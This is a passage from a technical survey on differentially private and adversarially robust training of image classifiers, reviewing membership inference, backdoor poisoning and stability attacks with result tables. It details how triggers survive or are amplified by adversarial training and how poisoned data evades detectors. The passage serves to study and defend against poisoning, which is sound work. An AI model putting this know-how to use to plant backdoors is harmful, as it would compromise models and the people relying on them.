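In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that earlier studies found poor robustness because of their hyperparameters, mainly the clipping norm and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Every private run in the table has ε = 2, and the attack is 20-step PGD with r = 2/255.

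| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |

Clean accuracy is 3 points higher in the third row than in the first, but robust accuracy is 54 points lower, with the same ε.

This fits the results of Boenisch and colleagues better than it first appears to. If C is so small that DP-SGD clips every gradient, one training step changes the weights by

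$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta\,C}{B}\Big(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,I)\Big)$$

where B is the batch size. Only the product ηC matters here, so a larger clipping norm has the same effect as a larger learning rate. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 and raised C, which lengthened the steps. At larger values of C some gradients escape clipping, but the noise in each step still grows in proportion to C.

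Bu and Zhang also give a theoretical explanation, using two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. The classifier adds up the input features and a threshold term b, the only number it learns. In ordinary training, examples from the wide class have larger gradients and pull b towards the value that is best for clean accuracy. Clipping gives every example about the same pull, so b can settle at a value that is better under attack. They prove that any b below the best clean value is optimal for some perturbation budget, but this would also be true of a b found without privacy. Their argument that clipping produces such a b leaves out the noise. Their simulation used ε = 15.

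When settings were chosen for robustness, the private CIFAR-10 model at ε = 2 scored 68.9% at r = 4/255, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary model. But trainers usually choose settings for clean accuracy. When Bu and Zhang selected the most accurate model from a grid search, the ordinary model scored 12.0% at the same r, and the private models scored 1.6%, 5.3% and 4.3% at ε = 2, 4 and 8.

The tests have weaknesses. All the attacks were gradient-based, so, unlike the boundary attack, they cannot rule out gradient masking. The PGD steps were 0.1 long, several times the entire budget. But a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size gave the same 68.9%, so the step size probably didn't distort that figure. Training only the last layer is also an easy case. When Bu and Zhang fine-tuned whole networks to recognise smiling faces, robust accuracy at r = 2/255 was about 10% for one private transformer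 and at most about 2% for every other network, private or not. They had not searched for robust settings in those experiments.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the loss under attack after DP-SGD and concludes that the privacy noise can make a network more vulnerable. This is compatible with Bu and Zhang's results, since their less robust runs had larger learning rates and therefore more noise per step. Robustness varied widely at the same ε, so the evidence as a whole favours Bu and Zhang's explanation over the idea that a small ε alone causes fragility. As the earlier studies warned, someone who tunes a private model only for clean accuracy may still get one that is less robust than an ordinary model.

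### What an attacker can learn from a robust model

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a given example was in the training set. For a model trained on hospital records, the answer may reveal that someone was a patient. Half the examples used to test the attack come from the training set, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested networks trained with six robust training methods. Their simplest attack classifies an example as a training-set member if the network gives its correct label a probability above a threshold. A second attack applies this test to an adversarial version of the example. The table shows results for the second attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, and for the better of the two attacks on the ordinary network.

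| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD, r = 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| PGD, r = 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| PGD, r = 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The middle columns explain most of the last column. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around the training images, but this stability carries over only partly to new images. At r = 8/255, an attacker could guess that an image is a member whenever PGD fails to change the network's prediction. This rule would be right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of the others, or 74.7% overall, which is almost as accurate as the measured attack.

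Song and colleagues found further support for this mechanism by removing 60 training images, ten at a time, and retraining. Confidence on the removed images changed more in the robust network than in the ordinary one, so individual images had more influence on the robust network. Differential privacy limits this influence. Leakage also grew when they used adversarial versions of more training images and when they made the network larger.

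Certified training can also leak which examples a network was trained on. On a set of face photographs, membership inference was right 76.1% of the time against a network trained with interval bound propagation, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the same training method reduced the figure from 57.1% to 52.7%. That network fit even its training images poorly, so they were hard to distinguish from other images. Song and colleagues used the threshold that worked best in each test, which a real attacker would have to estimate, for example by training similar models.

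*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) also links the leak to overfitting. On CIFAR-10, membership inference against the adversarially trained network became more accurate throughout training. After about 100 epochs it was more accurate than against the ordinary network, and the final accuracies were 77.7% and 72.2%, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained network had not overfitted and leaked less than the ordinary one, with inference accuracies of 50.9% and 54.9%. According to Tursynbek and colleagues, Hayes proved in 2020 that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set.

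The evidence is less settled for model inversion, another privacy attack, which tries to reconstruct training data, such as a recognisable face, from a trained model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against inversion work because they make the model rely on non-robust features, meaning patterns that an adversarial attack can easily change. Its method lets the trainer trade robustness for resistance to inversion. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) calls its result for adversarial training surprising under this theory and questions whether the link holds for model inversion in general.

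### Training with both methods

DP-Adv, which Bu, Li and Zhao proposed in 2021, puts the PGD attack inside DP-SGD. For each image in a batch, the program runs the attack against the current weights and replaces the image with the result. The rest of the update is ordinary DP-SGD. An earlier method, StoBatch, made the training data private first and built adversarial examples from the privatized data, which lowered accuracy and robustness more than DP-Adv does.

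Thakkar and colleagues doubt whether the usual ε applies to DP-Adv. The attack is not private, and over many epochs it produces many versions of the same image. If those versions count as separate examples, the weaker group-privacy guarantee applies.

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD seems to apply to DP-Adv too. It lets each step depend on the weights from earlier steps, because the accounting already includes the privacy loss from those steps. It requires that adding or removing one image change the sum of gradients by at most C in any step. In DP-Adv, each adversarial image depends only on its original and the current weights, and it contributes one clipped gradient. The ε should therefore be the same as for DP-SGD with the same noise, sampling and number of steps.

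This argument can fail when training uses several altered copies of each example, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* points out is common in adversarial training. If the gradients of ten copies are clipped separately, one original example can change the sum by 10C, and the accounting must treat the noise level σ as a tenth of its stated value. Averaging the ten gradients before clipping, as De and colleagues did with their cropped and flipped copies, avoids the problem. The joint method is also slow because it combines a multi-step attack with per-example clipping.

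Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv with a four-layer network. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Dataset | ε | r | Private only | Adversarial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.25 | 94.7% / not reported | 99.1% / 94.6% | 94.7% / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | 81.9% / not reported | 85.7% / 76.7% | 72.5% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 54.6% / not reported | 66.0% / 33.7% | 43.1% / 24.4% |

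The small network accounts for some of the low CIFAR-10 scores, since even adversarial training alone reached less than half the robust accuracy of the best published networks.

A membership inference attack on the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. This is encouraging but cannot confirm the stated ε. With ε = 3 and a negligible δ, differential privacy allows such an attack to be right up to e³/(1 + e³), or about 95%, of the time, so a network with a much weaker guarantee could produce the same result. Thakkar and colleagues also ran the attack on each class separately to address the group-privacy concern, and it was right 50% to 52% of the time. But that concern is about many versions of one image, and a class consists of many different images.

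Pre-training helps here too. Bu and Zhang adversarially trained the last layer of their pre-trained CIFAR-10 model with r = 2/255, with and without differential privacy, and tested it against 20-step PGD at that budget and larger ones.

| Training | Clean | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, robust settings, ε = 2 | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private and adversarial, ε = 2 | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
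| Private and adversarial, ε = 8 | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial only | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

At ε = 2, differential privacy lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 3 points on clean images and by 13 points under attack at r = 8/255. These models were tested only with the version of PGD whose steps were too long, so their true robustness may be lower.

The papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed above analyse the conflict between the two goals, but none offers a successor to DP-Adv. None of the studies of joint training tests the resulting models against backdoors, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest work is *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, which pairs DP-SGD with noise on the test image but uses no adversarial training. If the accounting argument for DP-Adv is right, the group-privacy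 bound on k poisoned examples also applies to a jointly trained model, because it depends only on ε, δ and k. The model's resistance to the trigger at test time would have to be measured, but judging by the accuracy figures, it would probably be weaker than after adversarial training alone.

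## Poisoning experiments on adversarially trained image models

Several groups have poisoned the training data of adversarially trained networks, with seemingly contradictory results. Adversarial training made a clean-label backdoor far more effective in one study, but some forms of it nearly eliminated backdoors in two others. The difference depends mostly on whether the adversarial attack used in training can remove or imitate the trigger.

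### A clean-label patch on three datasets

After ordinary training, the clean-label patch that Weng and colleagues tested worked on only 17.2% of MNIST test images. They repeated the attack on an adversarially trained network, and also on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each time, they patched 5% of the training images, all from the target class. The 5% cannot be a share of the whole ImageNet training set, because one class holds only about 0.1% of the images. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They used PGD for adversarial training, with r = 0.3 on MNIST and r = 8/255 on the other two datasets.

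| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues deliberately used a weak clean-label attack. They did not perturb the poisoned images to make the trigger easier to learn, as stronger attacks do, because the perturbations could interfere with adversarial training. They then made the trigger harder to notice in several ways. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after adversarial training.

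| Variation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 1 pixel (7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% / 57.0% | 31.1% / 69.8% | 3.7% / 18.2% |
| 1% of images poisoned | 8.4% / 52.6% | 15.2% / 88.9% | 0.6% / 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% / 59.9% | 31.4% / 95.1% | 3.4% / 63.5% |
| Watermark instead of a patch | 17.7% / 84.9% | 84.2% / 90.9% | 13.4% / 46.8% |
| No blue in a small region | not applicable | 33.5% / 72.4% | 1.1% / 16.4% |

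Adversarial training helped the attacker in every case. A single altered pixel was enough to control more than half of the test images on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Training for certified robustness had the same effect. With interval bound propagation at r = 0.4, a different MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 84.1%, but the patch worked on 92.4% of test images, compared with 36.3% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with only 0.5% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 81.8% after ordinary training and 100% after certified training. The certificates are still valid because they cover small changes to each pixel, and the patch makes large ones.

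A network's design can make a backdoor easier or harder to plant without a matching change in adversarial robustness, so some results do not fit a simple trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness. Weng and colleagues also tested denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, these layers alone gave no robustness to PGD but raised the patch's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, denoising layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% robust accuracy, and the patch worked on only 20.8% of images, barely more than after ordinary training.

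### Why a robust network learns the patch

Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise, such as the outline of an object. An ordinary network also uses faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can destroy. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns, so the network depends more on strong features, such as a patch that appears only in the target class.

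On MNIST with r = 0.3, PGD can dim a white patch from 1 to 0.7 and brighten an empty black corner from 0 to 0.3. These values are still easy to tell apart, so a network that relies on the corner will classify every patched 7 correctly, whatever PGD does to the rest of the image.

Adversarial training also makes the corner patch more useful to the network. An ordinary network recognises nearly all 7s by their shape, so learning the patch hardly lowers its loss. When PGD distorts the shape, the loss on 7s stays higher, and learning the patch lowers it more. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry produced a similar effect on purpose by perturbing their poisoned images before training, which the attacker doesn't need to do here because the trainer already perturbs the images.

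The blue-channel trigger seems to contradict this explanation. Adversarial training made it more effective, even though Weng and colleagues regard it as a non-robust feature because people hardly notice it. However, removing all the blue from a pixel can change its blue value by far more than 8/255. A trigger's effectiveness after adversarial training probably depends on whether the training attack is strong enough to remove it, rather than on whether people can see it.

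### Finding the poison and removing the backdoor

Weng and colleagues tested two methods for finding poisoned images before the final training run. Both first train an auxiliary network on all the data and examine the internal activations that images in the target class produce. Spectral signatures removes the images whose activations lie furthest from the average. Activation clustering splits the images into two groups and removes the suspicious one. The researchers helped both methods by supplying the target class to spectral signatures and choosing the more heavily poisoned group for activation clustering.

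The table gives the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that carried the patch.

| Method | Attack and training | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Dirty-label, ordinary | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Clean-label, adversarial | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | Dirty-label, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering | Clean-label, adversarial | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

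The clean-label figures are no better than chance. Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images, so poisoning 5% of the training set means poisoning half of the target class. If images were removed from that class at random, about 50% of those removed would also be poisoned. At the lower poisoning rates, the share would be 10% and 5%.

The comparison changes both the attack and the kind of network, so it does not show that adversarial training hides poison. A dirty-label image in the "cat" class might show a truck, and its activations would stand out for that reason alone. Separating the effects would require running the same attack on both kinds of network.

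After training, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the network choose that class. It then fine-tunes the network on images that carry the pattern but do not all belong to the class, so the network learns that the pattern does not predict the class. When the trigger was a complex watermark, Neural Cleanse reduced attack success as follows.

| Dataset | Attack and training | Before removal | After removal |
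|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty-label, ordinary | 99.7% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label, adversarial | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | Dirty-label, ordinary | 96.3% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | Clean-label, adversarial | 49.7% | 4.0% |

For simple patches, Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate to 2.3% or less on both kinds of network. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to gain both kinds of robustness. The idea is plausible because the pattern recovered from the adversarially trained network visibly resembled the real watermark. But this comparison also mixes label type with training method, and a clean-label backdoor may be easier to remove.

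### A trigger inside the budget

Manoj and Blum got the opposite result on MNIST. They drew an X in the top left corner of images, labelled them as the target digit and added them to the training set. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, so it was within the perturbation limit of their PGD training (r = 0.3). The table gives their results for the target digit 0.

| | No poison | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
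|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Training error under PGD, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Across all ten target digits, the attack success rate after adversarial training was at most 2% when up to 20% of the training set was poisoned, and between 3% and 6% when 30% was poisoned.

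This fits their argument that no classifier can classify both the clean and the poisoned images correctly under such an attack. PGD can draw an X on a clean 4 and erase it from a poisoned one, so the corner no longer predicts the label, and the network can fit either the clean labels or the false ones, but not both. With 30% poison, there are about 26,000 poisoned images and 54,000 clean images of the other nine digits, so fitting the clean labels gives the lower loss.

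The training error supports this account. With adversarial training, it rose almost one for one with the share of poison, because the network did not learn most of the false labels. With ordinary training, it was only 1% at every poisoning rate, because the network had learned them. On MNIST, someone using adversarial training could notice heavy poisoning from the training error alone.

The experiment was small, with a simple network, one trigger shape and two passes over the data. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because a network can become reasonably robust on its clean images, so a high robust loss is easy to notice.

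### Attacks that move pixels

Gao and colleagues tested whether a different threat model would help. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four kinds of adversarial training. One limited how much each pixel could change, and another limited the ℓ2 length of the whole change. Perceptual training limited the change in a network's internal features, as a proxy for what people notice. Spatial training moved pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

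The experiments used four backdoor attacks. One was a clean-label version of the *BadNets* patch, a 3 by 3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the images. Another, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, put patterns in the four corners of the image. The other two, Blended and WaNet, changed the whole image and used false labels. Blended mixes each image with a faint picture, such as Hello Kitty, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

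For the patch on CIFAR-10, attack success rose with the pixel budget up to r = 12/255, where it was 100% and clean accuracy was about 80%. At r = 16/255, attack success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell, to about 70%. Gao and colleagues conclude that Weng and colleagues' earlier finding was incomplete because it left out the size of the budget.

The attack's success may have fallen at 16/255 because a network trained against such strong perturbations fits the training data too poorly to learn from just 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class. Gao and colleagues do not test this explanation. PGD probably did not erase the patch, since that budget is only about 6% of the brightness range and a checkerboard of dark and bright squares would survive it. The larger budget stopped this attack, but the result does not provide a rule for choosing a budget in advance.

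Spatial training worked much better against the patch, reducing attack success from 100% to 3.03%. Clean accuracy was 84.21%, compared with 94.82% after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, so the network cannot rely on its exact form.

Random changes to the training images protected against backdoors less well than adversarial ones. When the trainer moved pixels at random, at a strength that gave about the same clean accuracy (83.68%) as the adversarial search, the patch attack still worked 44.98% of the time. Against the Blended attack, PGD training at r = 4/255 cut the success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while random noise with a similar effect on clean accuracy left it at 56.86%. Stronger random changes reduced attack success further but also lowered accuracy.

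No single threat model stopped every attack. The Blended attack still succeeded about 80% of the time after spatial training, and pixel-based training failed against patches at most perturbation budgets. Every type of adversarial training easily stopped WaNet, although its changes are the hardest for people to see.

### Composite training and the comparison with DP-SGD

Since a trainer does not know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined PGD at r = 2/255 with a spatial attack, which they called composite adversarial training. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and DP-SGD, this time with false labels on the *BadNets* images. Fine-Pruning and NAD repair a network after training and need some clean data. ABL looks for suspicious images early in training and then makes the network unlearn them. The table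 shows averages over seven triggers, along with the lowest and highest attack success.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 88.64% to 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 0% to 99.92% |
| NAD | 88.20% | 7.77% | 0.05% to 18.62% |
| ABL | 80.48% | 61.16% | 0% to 98.83% |
| DP-SGD | 70.74% | 75.51% | 4.13% to 99.92% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 0.18% to 5.48% |

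Composite training had the lowest average attack success and the smallest range. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points, twice as much as NAD did. A trainer who has some trusted images might accept NAD's slightly weaker protection in return for the extra accuracy. On CIFAR-100, composite training averaged 5.46% attack success, but one version of the Blended attack still worked 22.88% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%.

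Spatial adversarial training was essential against patch triggers. Combining pixel-based and perceptual training stopped Blended and WaNet but not BadNets or label-consistent triggers. Spatial training worked about equally well when combined with any of the other three types of adversarial training.

The DP-SGD result is weak evidence about differential privacy because Gao and colleagues set the noise level σ to only 0.1. If this is the usual multiple of the clipping norm, the noise is a tenth of the largest effect that one image can have on the gradient sum. A single step that includes a given image then has an ε of about 90 at δ = 0.00001, far above the usual limit of 10, and training takes thousands of steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the noise does not provide meaningful guarantees.

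The tested defense was gradient clipping with a little noise. With this defense, one random 2 by 2 patch succeeded only 4.13% of the time, but a 2 by 2 checkerboard still succeeded 99.69% of the time. Because the noise was small, this comparison cannot show whether DP-SGD at a small ε would have stopped the attacks. More noise would strengthen the privacy guarantee and probably lower the clean accuracy below 71%.

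### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they start from different levels of attack success. The dirty-label attacks worked almost every time after ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly make them more successful. The clean-label patches of Weng and colleagues started with success rates of 3.9% to 64.1%, which left plenty of room for an increase.

Label type does not explain everything, however. When Gao and colleagues used false labels, pixel-based training alone still failed against the *BadNets* patch, although the same kind of training had stopped Manoj and Blum's X. The important difference was the size of the trigger relative to the budget, since PGD could erase the faint X but not a high-contrast patch.

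Adversarial training can work against a trigger that exceeds the perturbation budget. Blended mixes an image with a picture at 10% strength, which can change a pixel by up to about 25/255, yet training at r = 4/255 was very effective against it. Gao and colleagues do not explain this. A faint trigger spread over the whole image may depend on many small differences, which PGD can weaken all at once, whereas a patch concentrates large differences in a few pixels.

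Trainers cannot enlarge the pixel budget enough to cover a bright patch, because PGD could then turn every image the same grey. Spatial training avoids this problem because it can disrupt a patch while leaving the rest of the picture recognisable. The trainer therefore has to guess the kind of trigger, and composite training is a way to prepare for two kinds at once.

### Attackers who expect adversarial training

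Gao and colleagues also tried an attack designed for adversarially trained networks. It altered 1% of the training images, without changing their labels, so that training on them would push the weights toward a backdoor. Against ordinary training, the attack's success rate rose from 1.66% to 48.68% as they allowed larger changes to the poisoned images. Against PGD training at r = 8/255, the rate never exceeded 2.79%.

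This is weak evidence of security. The attack was only moderately successful even on undefended networks, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. Weng and colleagues' plain patch, which involved no optimisation, succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same budget, although with five times as many poisoned images. Gao and colleagues also report this test only for PGD training, not for the composite method. An attacker who knew about composite training might design a trigger that survives both small pixel changes and small shifts.

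In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed adversarial training specifically against poisons and backdoors. Gao and colleagues call its protection unsatisfactory, but they did not include the method in their comparison.

Poisoning can also reduce robustness itself. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied what they call a stability attack, in which an attacker slightly changes the training images so that adversarial training produces a network with little robustness. The attack plants no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but it shows how an attacker can exploit the fixed perturbation budget.

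The simplest case uses data like those in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Each weak feature averages η for one class and −η for the other. Suppose r = 2η.

1. On clean data, adversarial training learns to ignore the weak features, because PGD can push their averages from η to −η.
2. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η towards its correct class, which raises its average to 3η.
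3. During training, PGD can now lower the average only to η. The weak features still predict the label, so the network keeps using them.
4. At test time the inputs are clean. An attack of size 2η pushes the averages from η to −η, and the network gives the wrong answer.

Tao and colleagues prove that the resulting linear classifier is the same one that ordinary training would give. For suitable settings, its robust accuracy is below 1%. Training with a budget of 3η would prevent this, because PGD could then reduce the poisoned weak features to zero.

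They also give a budget that is sufficient for any data. If the attacker changes a clean training image x by p, and p is no larger than r, then

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\ell\big(f(x+v),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|v\|\le 2r}\ell\big(f(x+p+v),y\big)$$

Every image within r of the clean image is also within 2r of the poisoned one. A low worst-case loss at 2r on the poisoned data therefore guarantees a low worst-case loss at r on the clean data. In practice, Tao and colleagues recommend a budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times r, since a larger budget than necessary reduces accuracy.

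The inequality also applies to some backdoors. If the labels are correct, and neither the trigger nor the poisoning changes an image by more than r, then a network with low worst-case loss at 2r resists the trigger on the clean versions of its training images. The inequality does not cover false labels or a high-contrast patch. It also provides no useful guarantee for networks whose worst-case loss remains high, as it does for current networks on CIFAR-10.

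### Triggers in unpoisoned networks

An attacker can sometimes find a working trigger without poisoning anything. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks downloaded from public sources for a fixed transformation that makes a network misclassify many different inputs but would not change a person's answer. They call such a weakness a natural backdoor.

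Every network had at least one backdoor. The study's detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. One ImageNet network classified 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images as the attacker's chosen class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. To search for such a patch, an attacker needs access to the network and a few sample inputs.

A natural trigger resembles an adversarial example, but the same pattern works on many images and may change a few pixels by a large amount. The usual adversarial training budget excludes such changes, just as it excludes a planted patch. The group cites earlier studies in which making networks more robust to small perturbations did little to remove these weaknesses. They report that retraining networks against the triggers they found removed the backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than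 2%. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

Natural triggers complicate the poisoning experiments, because a trigger that works after training on poisoned data might also have worked without the poison. Manoj and Blum checked for this by adversarially training a network without poison, and their X then succeeded at most 1% of the time. Weng and colleagues' main comparison has no such control for the adversarially trained networks. An arbitrary patch is much less likely to work by accident than one that an attacker has optimised, so the large increases they measured probably come from poisoning. It is less certain that poisoning explains the smaller differences between their triggers.

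### How far the results generalize

The defences in these experiments may behave differently on other data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for testing, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet classification task. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most tests used visible triggers with false labels.

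The review also reports about 2,800 successful runs of published defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Many defences that worked on the smaller images failed on ImageNet, either because the backdoor survived or because clean accuracy collapsed. NAD came second to composite training in the comparison by Gao and colleagues and was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 in the new tests, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Only Meta-Sift kept attack success at 1% or less on ImageNet while keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so some might perform better after tuning.

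Defences were also weak against clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-100, the defences that reduced the success of *Narcissus* the most also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. This matters for composite training because Gao and colleagues tested it against older attacks, and their final comparison included only one clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack.

Results can also vary between identical runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, with a *BadNets* patch on 0.5% of the images. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. Gao and colleagues give only one figure for each combination of trigger and defence, so chance could explain some of the gap between 4.13% and 99.69% for DP-SGD on two small patches. Composite training's consistently low figures across seven triggers are harder to attribute to chance.

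Abad and colleagues did not re-test adversarial training, so their results apply to it only by analogy. The broadest evidence is that pixel-based adversarial training can strengthen a clean-label patch. Weng and colleagues observed this on three datasets, including ImageNet, and with several triggers, though their ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of only 18.4%. The evidence for composite training comes from one small network design on two datasets of small images. All three groups used convolutional networks, so their results don't show how a robust vision transformer would respond to the same poison.

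## Poisoning experiments on differentially private models

DP-SGD stopped backdoors almost completely in two studies of central training, where one trainer holds all the data, and mostly failed in a third. The privacy guarantee can't explain the successes, because the attackers poisoned hundreds of images, far more than group privacy covers at any usual ε. Clipping and other training settings seem to matter more than ε. Clipping also provides much of the protection in federated learning, where many clients train one model together, but there the noise that honest clients add can hide an attack.

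### Clipping without noise

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on poisoned MNIST images. They inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and raised its label by one, so a patched 4 was labeled 5. For DP-SGD, they set the clipping norm to C = 1, and they also ran it with clipping but no noise.

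| Training | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.85% | 97.12% | 98.1% | 98.95% |
| Clipping, no noise | 0.23% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 97.84% |
| Clipping, σ = 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.31% | 97.4% |
| Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 97.7% |

Clipping alone stopped the attack, and adding noise made no visible difference. The second row used clipping without noise, which gives no finite ε, so the defence worked without differential privacy. The noise in the last two rows is too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, as it was when Gao and colleagues tested DP-SGD.

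Du and colleagues do not report ε for their backdoor experiments. The strongest noise they used was σ = 0.5, which by the usual accounting gives an ε of roughly 20 for the whole run. Attack success again stayed below 0.5%. They conclude that a differentially private model is naturally robust to backdoors, but the results in their table point to clipping as the cause. With 1% of the data poisoned, a batch of 200 images contained two poisoned ones on average. After clipping, those two could add at most a hundredth of C to the averaged gradient, however badly the network misclassified them.

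The same experiments suggest a way to find the poison. A network trained with clipping doesn't learn the poisoned images, so its loss on them stays high, whereas an ordinary network learns them and has a low loss on them. Du and colleagues ranked the training images by loss and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every poisoned image ranks above every clean one. With 1% poison, the score was 27.0% for the ordinary network, 92.1% with clipping alone and 95.1% with the best noise level. A trainer could discard the highest-ranked images and then train an ordinary network on the rest. This should work less well against clean-label attacks, because a network can classify a patched 7 with the label "7" correctly without learning the backdoor, so its loss on that image needn't be high.

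Noise did matter in another of their tests, which had no backdoor. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on digits mixed with some letters, and tried to detect the letters by their high reconstruction loss. When letters made up 10% of the data, the detection score was 72.2% with ordinary training, 77.8% with clipping, and 97.1% with clipping and noise of σ = 10, which corresponds to an ε well below 1. When letters made up only 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from 99.9% to 90.2%. Strong noise may therefore help against large amounts of poison that clipping cannot suppress, but the backdoor experiments never used that much.

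Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss on an outlier minus the loss on normal data when the training set contains c outliers. With losses between 0 and 1, the bound subtracts at least $2(e^{c\varepsilon}-1)$ from a gap that cannot exceed 1, so it is useful only if cε is below about 0.41. For 600 poisoned images, which is 1% of MNIST, this requires an ε below 0.0007, so the theorem does not explain the results in the table.

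### The length and direction of poisoned gradients

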